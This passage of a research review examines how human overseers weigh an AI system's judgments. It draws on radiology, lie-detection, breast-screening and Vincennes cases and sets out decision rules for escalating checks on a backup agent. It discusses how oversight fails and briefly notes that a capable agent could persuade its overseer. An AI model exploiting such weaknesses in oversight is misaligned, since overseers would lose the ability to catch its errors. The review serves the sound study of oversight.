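Extra information should not make an ideal reasoner less accurate on average, so the harm must come from how the radiologists used it. To find out, Agarwal and colleagues used the 68 radiologists who had read the same cases both with and without the predictions. They fitted this formula:

log(stated odds) = b × log(strength of the AI system's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

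Odds are a probability divided by 1 minus that probability. The strength of the evidence is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the system's prediction is if the condition is present than if it is absent. For a Bayesian, b and d are both 1, and the likelihood ratio includes only what the prediction adds to the radiologist's own evidence.

The radiologists gave their own evidence nearly full weight (d = 0.88) and the system's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved (b = 0.26). They also seemed to treat the two as conditionally independent, although both came from the same X-ray. A version of the formula that included this mistake fitted far better than two versions without it, with a misfit score of 3.25 against 32.2 and 29.3. The same assumption causes the double counting that Nalisnick and colleagues found in the confusion-matrix rule.

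Suppose that an overseer weighs evidence as these radiologists did, and that 5% of backups are lost:

| What the parties know | Overseer alone | AI system | Right answer | Overseer after seeing the AI system's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer knows only the 5% figure, and the AI system has read the disk diagnostics | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| Both have read the same dashboard | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
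| Both have read the dashboard, and the overseer has also called the hosting provider | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.71 |

The overseer reacts too little when the system has new evidence and too much when it has none. In the last row, the overseer moves away from the system's figure because 0.3 is well above the 5% base rate, so on its own it looks like evidence of a loss. Similarly, when the system gave a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, the radiologists raised their own probabilities on average, whereas a Bayesian would have lowered them.

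Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the readings by how the system's evidence looks on its own, compared with what it really adds to the radiologist's evidence:

| The evidence on its own looks | Share of readings | Effect of seeing the prediction on distance from the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Right in direction, but no stronger than it should | 25.1% | −0.095 (better) |
| Right in direction, but too strong | 52.4% | +0.032 (worse) |
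| Wrong in direction | 22.5% | +0.042 (worse) |

Weighted by their shares, these effects almost cancel out, which fits the lack of any average gain.

The two mistakes need different remedies. Someone who only underweights the system's evidence still moves in the right direction, just not far enough, so the system never makes their decisions worse, whereas double counting can. Telling overseers to trust an AI system more would correct the underweighting but increase the harm from double counting. It seems better to tell them which evidence the system has used, so that they can work out what is new.

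### Splitting the cases instead

Agarwal and colleagues also calculated who should handle each case, given the system's prediction and a cost of $10 for a radiologist's time. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI system should decide almost every case alone. If it costs much more, radiologists should be involved in about half the cases, and in most of those they should not see the prediction. If radiologists updated like Bayesians, the best policy would show them the prediction far more often.

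This result is striking, but copying the policy in oversight would be risky because it chooses cases by the system's own prediction. When the system is confidently wrong, nobody else looks at the case. That may be acceptable if the aim is to reduce the average harm from mistakes, but the overseer of a backup agent is there to catch these mistakes.

The participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who originally read the same images, and bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference. But unlike in routine practice, no patient's care depended on the answers. Agarwal and colleagues also leave open whether training could correct the mistakes and whether the results apply to generative AI.

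### When a person and a classifier can beat either one

The radiologists had to combine the two sources in their heads. When a formula combines them instead, the pair often does better. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out when this happens. They used 1,200 photographs in 16 categories, such as bears and bicycles, and distorted each at four levels to make 4,800 images. People classified the images and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers did the same task, and the people never saw the classifiers' answers. Nalisnick and colleagues later reused the human judgments.

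In the model, each party gives every category a score made up of a signal and some noise. Let h and m be the strength of the person's and the classifier's signals relative to their noise. The correlation ρ describes how closely their noise matches once the true category is fixed. It is 0 if the two are conditionally independent and close to 1 if they tend to make the same errors. The strength of the pair is then

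√[ (h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²) ]

If the two are equally good, this simplifies to h × √(2 / (1 + ρ)). Steyvers and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, which makes the pair about 20% stronger than either alone. They estimated a correlation of about 0.7 for two people or two classifiers, which gives a gain of only about 8%. A classifier can therefore be a more useful partner than a second person, even if it is slightly less accurate.

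With the correlations that Steyvers and colleagues used for their predictions, a pair made up of a person and a classifier beats both a pair of people and a pair of classifiers only if the weaker member has at least 70% to 80% of the stronger one's signal strength. AlexNet, the weakest of the five classifiers, did not always meet this condition.

Averaged over the five classifiers, the mixed pairs were right on 93.3% of the least distorted images and 74.8% of the most distorted ones. When the formula left out both parties' confidence and their typical mistakes, these figures fell to 89.5% and 63.6%. The classifiers' confidence contributed most to accuracy. The person's three-level rating added only 0.5 to 1 percentage point when the formula included everything else, but it takes almost no effort to collect.

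Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, got similar gains from a simpler formula that weights each answer by how confident the person or model was in it. On the most distorted images, most classifiers beat people, yet adding a person to one or two classifiers always improved accuracy. The same was true in a second task, where neuroscientists and three Llama 2 language models had to tell a study's real summary from an altered copy. In this task, teams with a person no longer reliably beat teams of models when the formula ignored confidence.

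Yáñez and colleagues chose models only slightly better than the neuroscientists, because a much better model may leave a person with nothing to add. Llama 2 is several generations old, so the gain could be smaller with current models.

### The average over 106 experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's output. The table compares the two together with whichever performed better alone. The effect size, Hedges' g, is the difference in performance in standard deviations.

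| Experiments | Effect size |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content, such as text or images | +0.19 |
| AI system better alone | −0.54 |
| Person better alone | +0.46 |

The average loss is small, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. The gain for creative tasks does not differ significantly from zero, but it does differ significantly from the loss for decisions. An overseer's judgment about a backup is a decision, and so are most responses to a conflicting answer.

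People with AI help did much better than people alone, at +0.64. This is a weaker test because, as *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out, a person whose AI system is more accurate than they are can pass it just by copying the system's answers, which raises the question of why the person is involved at all.

An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, described by Vaccaro and colleagues, shows the effect of relative skill most clearly. The AI system was right 73% of the time on both tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the system's help, which was still worse than the system alone. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, people who are worse at a task,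 and so need an AI system's help more, are also worse at telling when it is wrong.

Showing the system's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average, but results varied so much between experiments that the averages are weak evidence about any particular setup. Comparing against the better of the two parties is also slightly harsh, because picking the higher of two noisy scores tends to overstate how good that party is, and in practice an overseer may not know beforehand which party will be better.

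As AI systems improve, more tasks will fall into the group with the largest losses. Overseers may still be useful on those tasks, since most of these experiments count every mistake equally and so give no extra credit for catching a serious one.

### Agreement that carries no information

Some designers want to show overseers whether different parts of an AI system agree. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this with 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced. GPT-5.1 assessed each listing three times, from the photographs alone, from the technical details alone, and from both together. Half the participants saw only the combined assessment, which served as the AI's advice, and the other half also saw the two partial assessments.

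Mishra and colleagues chose the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the partial assessments agreed. Agreement therefore gave no reason to trust the advice more. The participants did so anyway:

| Partial assessments | What participants did | Assessments hidden | Assessments shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Followed correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Agree | Overrode wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
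| Disagree | Followed correct advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Disagree | Overrode wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

When participants saw that the assessments agreed, they followed the advice more often and caught fewer of its errors. Seeing them disagree had almost no effect. Both assessments came from the same model, so they could easily share an error.

Average accuracy was nonetheless higher among participants who saw the advice with the partial assessments and written explanations (66.9%) than among those who saw only the advice (61.8%). They did better because they followed the advice more often, and the advice was usually right. Someone who always followed it would have scored 75%. The fall in caught errors matters more to an overseer, though it was measured on only eight listings with wrong advice in each group.

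The participants' lack of response to disagreement is harder to interpret. Disagreement did not predict errors in this experiment, so they were right to ignore it. They also never learned whether their answers were correct, so even if disagreement had predicted errors, they couldn't have discovered this.

Earlier studies of displayed second opinions found stronger reactions. According to Mishra and colleagues, Lu and colleagues showed people a second opinion next to an AI system's advice. When the second opinion disagreed, people relied less on the advice, whether or not the advice was right. When people saw advice from a panel of AI advisers, unanimity made them rely on the panel too much, and wide disagreement made them hesitate. In another study, people treated agreement between dependent sources as independent confirmation, even after researchers told them that only independent support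 should count.

One of the studies they describe had a better outcome, in that inconsistencies within a single explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular. Such an inconsistency may show people what to check, whereas a second opinion shows only that somebody disagrees. General suspicion doesn't help an overseer much, because it lowers trust in correct and incorrect answers alike. A display of disagreement would probably work better if it also showed the overseer which facts were in dispute and how often similar disagreements had turned out to be errors.

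### Confident accusations

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, found that people seemed to give way less readily to an AI system that was more confident, contrary to what one might expect. They asked 373 people to judge whether written statements about events such as car accidents were true. Each statement came with a score from a fictitious AI lie detector that was right either 54% or 89% of the time, and participants knew which. The detector and the participants used the same scale, from certain lie to certain truth, which the analysis converted to 0–100.

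When the detector labeled a statement a lie, participants placed it 19 points closer to "truth" on average. When it labeled a statement true, they placed it only 5 points closer to "lie". In both cases, the average shift grew with the detector's confidence.

Deviations grew with the detector's confidence partly because of how they were measured. Someone who ignored the detector and always answered 50 would be 5 points away from a score of 45 and 45 points away from a score of 5, so their deviation would rise with the detector's confidence even though that confidence had no effect on them. Loconte and colleagues also looked at the size of the deviations regardless of direction, which grew with confidence only when the detector labeled a statement a lie. They attribute this partly to a reluctance to accuse people, but a general habit of believing people could produce some of the same pattern.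 With the more accurate detector, the size of the deviations did not vary with confidence when both labels were combined. The evidence that confidence itself makes people deviate from the detector is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests.

The harm from rejecting good advice is clearer. The accurate detector had an AUROC of 0.90 on its own, but people who used it reached only 0.76. People who used the inaccurate detector reached 0.57, which was not significantly different from that detector's own 0.54. Participants who thought they were better than the detector at spotting lies tended to deviate from it more. Participants had no financial reason to be accurate.

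An AI system that reports a lost backup may also be accusing someone, such as the technician who said the backup had worked. If people resist accusations in particular, it might help if the system reported the backup's state separately from any suggestion of who is to blame. The experiment did not test this.

### Practice, stakes and newer models

People in these experiments have had little chance to learn when an AI system is wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 74 papers that reported the 106 experiments analysed by Vaccaro and colleagues. In a typical study, participants had one session with no practice and never found out whether they had been right. The median number of cases was 30. Only 10 papers included such feedback, and none tested its effect by giving it to only some participants.

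| Conditions | Effect size without feedback | Effect size with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| AI system explained its answers | −0.31 | +0.30 |

As before, the effect sizes compare people working with AI against whichever did better alone. In the first row, the difference between the columns could be due to chance. The evidence for a difference is stronger in studies with explanations, perhaps because feedback lets people learn which explanations to trust. But studies that gave feedback may have differed from the others in ways that Berger and colleagues could not account for, and only an experiment that varies feedback could show whether it caused the difference.

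If feedback does help, regular test restores would give the overseer practice as well as protecting the data.

Low stakes could bias the results in either direction. Participants in the car-buying experiment earned a fixed £2.50 and those in the lie-detection experiment £1.80, and nobody bought a car or faced an accusation. With real data at risk, an overseer might check more carefully, or might defer to the system to avoid blame. The participants also expected disagreements, since their whole task was to make judgments alongside an AI system. An overseer who has approved hundreds of correct reports in a row may not be looking for a disagreement.

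The AI systems were also limited. CheXpert dates from 2019, the experiments in the meta-analysis had all appeared by mid-2023, and even GPT-5.1 is no longer among the leading models. In the radiology, used-car and lie-detection experiments, the system gave only a fixed answer, sometimes with a short explanation. A current agent can reply to an overseer's objections, fetch a log file or run the test restore itself. These abilities could settle many disagreements quickly, but they also give a mistaken agent more ways to persuade the overseer.

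## Records of disagreement in hospitals and in one military accident

Unlike those experiments, records from everyday work cover years of decisions with real consequences. But they usually lack a reliable answer for every case and seldom show what the person believed before seeing the machine's output. They are therefore much more useful for measuring how often people and AI systems disagree than for determining who was right.

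### Blood clots on lung scans

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies an American health system that introduced an AI system for finding pulmonary embolisms, which are blood clots that block arteries in the lungs. The data cover 117,063 scans from 2012 to 2024, read by 389 radiologists at eight sites. The sites started using the AI system at different times between August 2019 and July 2022.

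The system only answers yes or no. When it finds a clot, an orange alert appears in the radiologist's software with a picture of the suspicious area. The radiologist then decides, and the researchers used language software to extract that decision from the written report. With one word from each side, the only possible measure of disagreement is whether the two answers differ. Both answers are available for 53,880 scans:

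| | Radiologist: clot | Radiologist: no clot |
|---|---|---|
| AI system: clot | 8.9% | 1.7% |
| AI system: no clot | 1.6% | 87.8% |

The average radiologist agreed with 97% of the system's negative findings and 84% of its positive ones. The table suggests a simple explanation for this gap, which is that clots are rare. The two kinds of disagreement were about equally common, so they make up a larger share of the positive findings, which are fewer. The gap is just as wide with the roles reversed, since the system agreed with 98% of the radiologists' negative findings and 85% of their positive ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues instead take the gap as a sign that radiologists accept negative findings more readily.

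Radiologists rejected about 30% of the system's flags in the first year and about 12% by the second, and the rate then roughly leveled off. Throughout, they found a clot in 2–3% of the scans the system had marked negative.

Individual radiologists differed widely. The rejection rate at the 95th percentile fell from about 65% to 30% by the second year, then rose to about 50% by the fifth. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have deferred too much at first and later become more independent. But different people may have been at that percentile each year, and many radiologists saw very few flags. The 44 who read the fewest scans read 300 in total and saw less than one flag each on average.

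How carefully a radiologist looked at the flags also can't be judged from their rejection rate. The quarter of radiologists who looked at the alert's picture least often (8% of the time) and the quarter who looked most often (45%) both rejected 19% of flags. A group in between, who looked 26% of the time, rejected 9%. Those who looked least may have been ignoring the alerts, while those who looked most may have been finding reasons to reject them.

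### Deaths and second scans

An earlier analysis of the same records compared 30-day mortality across the four combinations of answers. Compared with patients for whom neither the radiologist nor the AI system reported a clot, mortality was 3.4 percentage points higher when both did, 4.0 points higher when only the AI system did, and 5.5 points higher when only the radiologist did.

These figures can't show whether the radiologist or the AI was right. Very sick patients are more likely to die, and their scans may also be harder to read. Treatment differs too, because a patient normally gets blood thinners if the radiologist reports a clot but not if the radiologist rejects the flag. The extra deaths after rejected flags could come from missed clots or from other illnesses.

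Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also say that patient mortality did not change after the system arrived, but their table shows 30-day mortality rising from 4.3% to 5.1%, about five standard errors, while one-year mortality hardly changed. The increase is weak evidence about the AI system because this is only a before-and-after comparison, the later period included the pandemic, and the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%.

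Second scans might seem more informative. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI reading, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. The paper reports percentages for those whose first scan caused a disagreement, and these imply very small groups:

| Who saw a clot on the first scan | Patients with a second scan | Second scan: neither saw a clot | Second scan: both saw a clot | Second scan: same disagreement |
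|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the radiologist | About 48 | 54.2% | 14.6% | 31.2% |
| Only the AI system | About 26 | 65.4% | 30.8% | 0% |

A clear second scan is poor evidence that there was never a clot, because clots can dissolve under treatment. Even when both parties had seen a clot on the first scan, they both saw one on the second in only 36% of cases. More than half of the second scans in the top row appear to show that the AI system had been right, but some of those patients may have had clots that treatment dissolved.

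In the bottom row, about eight patients later had a clot that both parties saw. The radiologist may have missed some of these clots on the first scan, and others may have formed between the scans. With 26 patients, the true share could be from about 15% to 50%.

The patients with second scans were also a selected group. Doctors presumably ordered another scan when they were still worried, and fewer than 10% of patients in every group had one within 30 days. The table excludes patients who recovered at home after a radiologist rejected a flag, as well as those who died before a second scan.

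### Learning or deference

Radiologists may have rejected fewer flags because they learned which ones to trust, or because they stopped checking them. The drop in the rejection rate is compatible with both explanations. Suppose 12 of every 100 flags are false. If radiologists reject 30 flags per 100 in the first year, at least 18 of those are real clots. If they reject 12 per 100 in the second year, they may have learned to identify the false flags perfectly. Or they may have rejected 5 false flags and 7 real clots, and so accepted 7 false alarms.

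To tell whether radiologists were learning or deferring, experts would have to read a random sample of flagged scans from each year without seeing the AI system's answer or the original report. Radiologists who were learning would reject fewer of the real clots over time but just as many of the false flags, while radiologists who were deferring would reject fewer of both. The sample must include flags that radiologists accepted, because any errors caused by deference would be among them.

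A record of each radiologist's answer before the alert would also help. The typical radiologist in this study had opened the scan before the alert arrived in 99.7% of cases, but the data contain only the final report.

The flags may also have changed. If the system had flagged the same share of scans each year, radiologists rejecting 18 fewer of every 100 flags would have raised the share of all scans with a diagnosed clot by about 2 percentage points. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues saw no change in that share, but it varied between 7% and 14% from month to month, which could hide a rise of this size. They say the system's core function stayed the same. But they counted the years from the first installation in 2019, and other hospitals joined later, so the mix of patients and radiologists also changed.

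Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York, compared its radiologists with software from the company Aidoc on 32,501 scans and had experts review the disagreements (Iversen, 2026, *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*). The experts sided with the radiologist in 85.6% of the cases where only the software reported a clot and in 89.8% of those where only the radiologist did. The trade magazine Respiratory Therapy puts the overall figure at 88.7%.

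AuntMinnie's 2024 conference report, *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, lists 708 disagreements between radiologists and the software. If the software was right in 11.3% of them, reviewing them all would uncover about 80 mistakes by radiologists, or one for every nine reviews. The reviews may well be worthwhile, since untreated pulmonary embolism kills more than 30% of patients.

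According to the same conference report, the software was right in 23% of the disagreements, about twice the later figure. Either the experts' verdicts or the way of counting them must have changed in between, so even an expert review isn't a fixed standard. This review covered only disagreements, so it also missed any shared errors.

### Arbitration in breast screening

In breast screening by the British National Health Service (NHS), two people read each mammogram. If they disagree about whether to recall the woman for further tests, the case goes to arbitration, where readers look at it again and make the final decision. Some centers also arbitrate cases in which both readers want a recall.

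Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested what would happen if an AI system from Google replaced the second reader in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. After exclusions, they used 45,602 old mammograms from two London centers, so they knew which women had developed cancer over the next 39 months. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then arbitrated the cases as they would in a clinic, but their decisions did not affect the patients.

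In the table, "before" counts a case as a recall if either reader wanted one.

| | Two people, before arbitration | Two people, after | Person and AI system, before | Person and AI system, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled: cancers found at this screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Recalled: cancers found before the next screening | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Recalled: cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
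| Not recalled: women without cancer | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

More than twice as many of the later cancers received a recall vote at the earlier screening with the AI system as with two people. Arbitration removed most of this gain. The final recall rates were not significantly different, at 4.2% with two people and 3.9% with the AI system. The AI system halved the number of human readings but increased the number of arbitrations by 53%. Warren and colleagues estimate that the system would save 40% of the reading time if one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings.

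The arbitrators overruled the AI system on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. Doctors found 13 of these cancers at the same screening, 28 before the next one and 52 at the next one. The marks that the system made on the images suggest that not all 93 decisions were human mistakes. Experts had recorded the cancer's true location for 84 of the women. In 36 of them, the system had marked the wrong place, so it was right to recall the woman but for the wrong reason. In another 20, it had marked the cancer along with other areas. It had marked only the cancer in 24 women, and in the last four it had found one cancer but not another.

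A frame of discernment with only "recall" and "don't recall" hides these differences. The arbitrators could correctly reject a mark on healthy tissue and still be recorded as having dismissed a cancer. If the frame had included the location, the data would have shown that both parties were wrong in some of these cases.

With the AI system, arbitration also spared about 3,900 women without cancer from being recalled for further tests, but about 117 women with a current or later cancer were not recalled either. That is about 33 unnecessary recalls avoided for each woman with cancer who was not recalled. Whether this is a good trade-off depends on how much harm a recall does and how much an earlier diagnosis would have helped.

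### What the readers could have seen

A cancer that appears later may not have been visible at screening. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) examined 119 cancers found between screenings in Switzerland. Looking back at the earlier mammograms, radiologists found no visible abnormality in 69% of them.

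*Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* compares an AI system's scores with the judgments of radiologists who reviewed the mammograms knowing the later diagnoses. The system gave its highest risk score to 17 of 46 cancers found between screenings. The radiologists judged that only 8 of the 46 were clear misses and that 19 were correct negatives. A reader who dismissed a high score could therefore have been reasonable given what was visible, although the system may have detected signs that people can't see.

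In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI system read the mammograms first and a person read them second. The second readers missed cancer in 45 readings. The AI system had also missed it in 32 of these and had flagged it in the other 13. Even if the readers had resolved every disagreement correctly, they would have avoided fewer than a third of these misses.

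### Sending only some cases to people

A screening program could instead let the AI system handle low-risk mammograms and send only the others to people. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* found that, in Norwegian data, the 70% of examinations with the lowest AI risk scores contained 1.8% of the cancers that radiologists had detected. If nobody had read those examinations, the program would have missed these cancers at that screening. The 10% with the highest scores contained 93% of the cancers radiologists had detected and 38% of those that appeared between screenings.

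These figures come from past screenings, so they don't show how radiologists would respond to the scores. The overruled recalls in the British study suggest that radiologists would dismiss many early warnings. People would never read 70% of the examinations, so the program would learn of the system's mistakes there only when patients were later diagnosed with cancer, unless it sent people a random sample of those examinations to read.

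### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the crew believed the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter, and several of them thought it was descending toward the ship. The ship's combat system, Aegis, recorded it climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code. Aegis tracked aircraft but did not identify their type, so it was much simpler than a modern AI system, but the case is still relevant because the people in charge of it held a belief that contradicted its data.

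The mistake about the aircraft's identity came first. Soon after the airliner took off, an operator saw a military code on his display. He had selected the airliner, but his equipment was probably still receiving signals from the area around the airport, where a military plane on the ground may have sent the code. He reported a possible F-14, and another crew member added the label "F-14" to the aircraft on the ship's large screens. Meanwhile, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats and turning so sharply that loose equipment fell from the desks.

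The table compares the altitudes that the system recorded with what individual crew members later remembered.

| Distance from the ship | Recorded altitude | Altitude a crew member remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10 nautical miles (missile launch) | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

When the airliner was between 15 and 12 miles away, the crew member responsible for tracking information began reporting that it was losing altitude. The captain decided to fire about 20 to 30 seconds later.

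The investigators suggested that stress had led this crew member to distort the data until it fitted the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". They also thought he might have misread his display, or that others might have mistaken distances for altitudes.

Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a Navy history, gives a different explanation. The system had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and given the old number to an American jet that was descending far away. When the captain asked about 4474, the answer correctly described the jet, not the airliner. The 1988 investigation ruled out a mix-up because 4131 had never referred to two aircraft at once, but this doesn't rule out a question about the old number. The investigation's timeline also shows 4474 at 110 miles and 448 knots, close to the 445 knots the ship later reported for its target, whereas the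 airliner was flying at about 385 knots. If Cox is right, the crew and the system were describing two different aircraft rather than disagreeing about one, much like an overseer who checks Monday's backup while the AI system checks Tuesday's.

### What an alarm would have needed

An alarm can compare two beliefs only if it has access to both. The crew had entered the label "F-14", but Aegis did not estimate the aircraft's type itself. It could at most have warned that its own data for this aircraft contained no military code. Aegis did have a precise record of the altitude, but nobody had entered the word "descending". Crew members said it aloud on an overloaded voice circuit, and at least one of them didn't give a track number.

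To detect the contradiction, the system would have needed each report of a climb or descent as data, along with the aircraft's track number. Software could now transcribe such reports, though shouting and missing track numbers would still cause errors. An alarm would then have had to get the captain's attention within 20 to 30 seconds, during a gun battle.

A better display might have been enough to correct the error, without any information about what the crew believed. The large screens could not show live altitudes, so officers had to look at small readouts on their consoles. The officer who advised the captain on air threats had one in front of him but passed on the reports without checking it. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended looking into a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens.

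Disagreement between people could also have served as a warning. One officer on the Vincennes told the captain that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised his hand in acknowledgment. The captain of a nearby ship, USS Sides, concluded that the aircraft was an airliner. According to Cox, the Sides captain did not pass this on because he assumed that the Vincennes had better information.

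It is unclear whether correcting the reported altitude would have saved the airliner. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack and this one had not answered any warnings. Investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

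Readers of the case know that the aircraft was an airliner, but the crew had reason to expect a fighter. In the month before, American ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military planes and only two were commercial. Investigators examined these seven minutes in detail only because they ended in disaster. Without similar records from uneventful days, nobody can tell how often a crew's spoken reports contradicted the ship's data harmlessly, or how many false alarms comparing the two would have produced.

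## When a disagreement should be escalated, and to whom

An overseer who disagrees with an AI system can act on their own belief, the system's belief, or a mixture of the two. The overseer can also escalate, which means pausing the decision to get a further check, such as a test restore, a second reader or a manager's ruling. Checks take time and money, so nobody can escalate everything. Decision theory gives a rule for when a check is worth doing, which depends on the stakes and the combined belief, not on how far apart the two beliefs are.

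### What a check is worth

Suppose the backup has only two states, intact and not intact. Deleting the originals gains 1 if the backup is intact, because it frees the disk, and loses 19 if it is not. Keeping them gains and loses nothing. If p is the probability that the backup is intact, the expected gain from deleting is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 19 = 20p − 19

This is positive only if p is above 0.95. (The company's earlier limit, a 1% chance of loss, would fit a loss of 99.)

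A perfect check would let the company delete the originals exactly when that is safe. Its value is the expected loss it avoids. If p is below 0.95, the company would otherwise keep the originals and miss a gain of 1 with probability p. If p is above 0.95, it would delete them and lose 19 with probability 1 − p. So

value of a perfect check = p if p is at most 0.95, and 19 × (1 − p) if p is higher

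The company should buy the check if this value exceeds the cost. Suppose it has to decide about two backups, one of photos and one of email:

| | Photos | Email |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's probability of "intact" | 0.97 | 0.6 |
| AI system's probability of "intact" | 0.85 | 0.1 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.03 bits | 0.21 bits |
| Conflict coefficient (K) | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Best action on the overseer's belief | Delete | Keep |
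| Best action on the AI system's belief | Keep | Keep |
| Equal-weight average | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| Value of a perfect check | 0.91 | 0.35 |

The overseer and the AI disagree much more about the email than about the photos, but only their disagreement about the photos affects what happens to the originals. An alarm based on either measure would wrongly send the email case to the overseer first.

Checking the email could still be worthwhile if the burden of checking is less than 0.35, because it might show that deletion is safe. So a check can be useful even when both parties agree about the action. It can also be useful when they agree about the probability. If both put "intact" at exactly 0.95, their divergence is zero, but a perfect check is worth 0.95, the maximum possible.

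### How the answer depends on the pooling

These values use the plain average of the two beliefs. Other ways of combining them give different answers:

| Belief the company acts on | Photos: chance intact | Photos: value of check | Email: chance intact | Email: value of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Overseer's alone | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
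| AI system's alone | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Dempster's rule | 0.995 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Bayes' rule, if 95% of backups are intact | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With linear pooling, the company would delete the photo originals without a check if it gave the overseer's belief a weight above 0.83. Dempster's rule also favors deletion, but it counts the base rate twice. With Bayes' rule, which counts it once, the company would keep the originals.

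The company rarely knows which row is right, but it can calculate the value of a check under each method it considers plausible and compare the lowest value with the cost. A test restore of the photos that costs 0.05 is worth running in every row. If it costs 0.5, the choice depends on whether Dempster's rule is appropriate, which a record of past cases would help to settle.

### Checks that can be wrong

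Most checks are imperfect, including a second person's opinion. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, describe a method that the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer developed for such cases. It gives two limits, and an imperfect test is useful only if the probability lies between them. For the backup, let s be the share of intact backups that pass a quick test and f the share of bad ones that pass anyway:

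lower limit = 19f / (19f + s)

upper limit = 19(1 − f) / (19(1 − f) + 1 − s)

If s is 0.95 and f is 0.1, the limits are 0.67 and 0.997. The company would keep the originals below 0.67 even after a pass, and delete them above 0.997 even after a failure. For the photos, at the average belief of 0.91, the test is worth 0.69. For the email, at 0.35, it is worth nothing because a pass would raise the probability only to 0.84. If the test itself costs anything, the useful range is narrower.

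Running two tests can be worthwhile even when running only one is not. If the email backup passes two tests that are independent given its true state, the probability that it is good rises to 0.98, and the company can go ahead with the deletion. Planning to run both tests is worth 0.19. But the second test adds nothing if it always makes the same mistakes as the first.

All this assumes someone can say how bad a loss would be. Doctors find the equivalent judgment hard. In the studies de Rooij and colleagues reviewed, calculations put the threshold for treating one form of tuberculosis at a probability of about 2–3%, while most doctors said they would not treat below 20–50%. This may be because doctors give more weight to deaths they cause by treating than to deaths they allow by not treating. Overseers may weigh the harm from approving a deletion in the same way.

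### Whom to ask

A check is more valuable if the person who does it is reliable. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives a rule for a junior AI agent that can hand a task to a more senior one. When the junior agent has finished its work, it should escalate if

its confidence in its answer < q − (cost of asking) / (cost of an error)

where q is the chance that the senior party answers correctly. This is the deferral rule with a charge for asking. If an error costs 20 and asking costs 1, an agent facing a perfect senior should escalate whenever its confidence is below 0.95. If the senior is right 90% of the time, the limit falls to 0.85.

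The rule assumes that the senior's answer replaces the junior's. If someone combines the two answers instead, what matters is how much the new source adds. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define this added value as

value of both sources together − value of the source one already has

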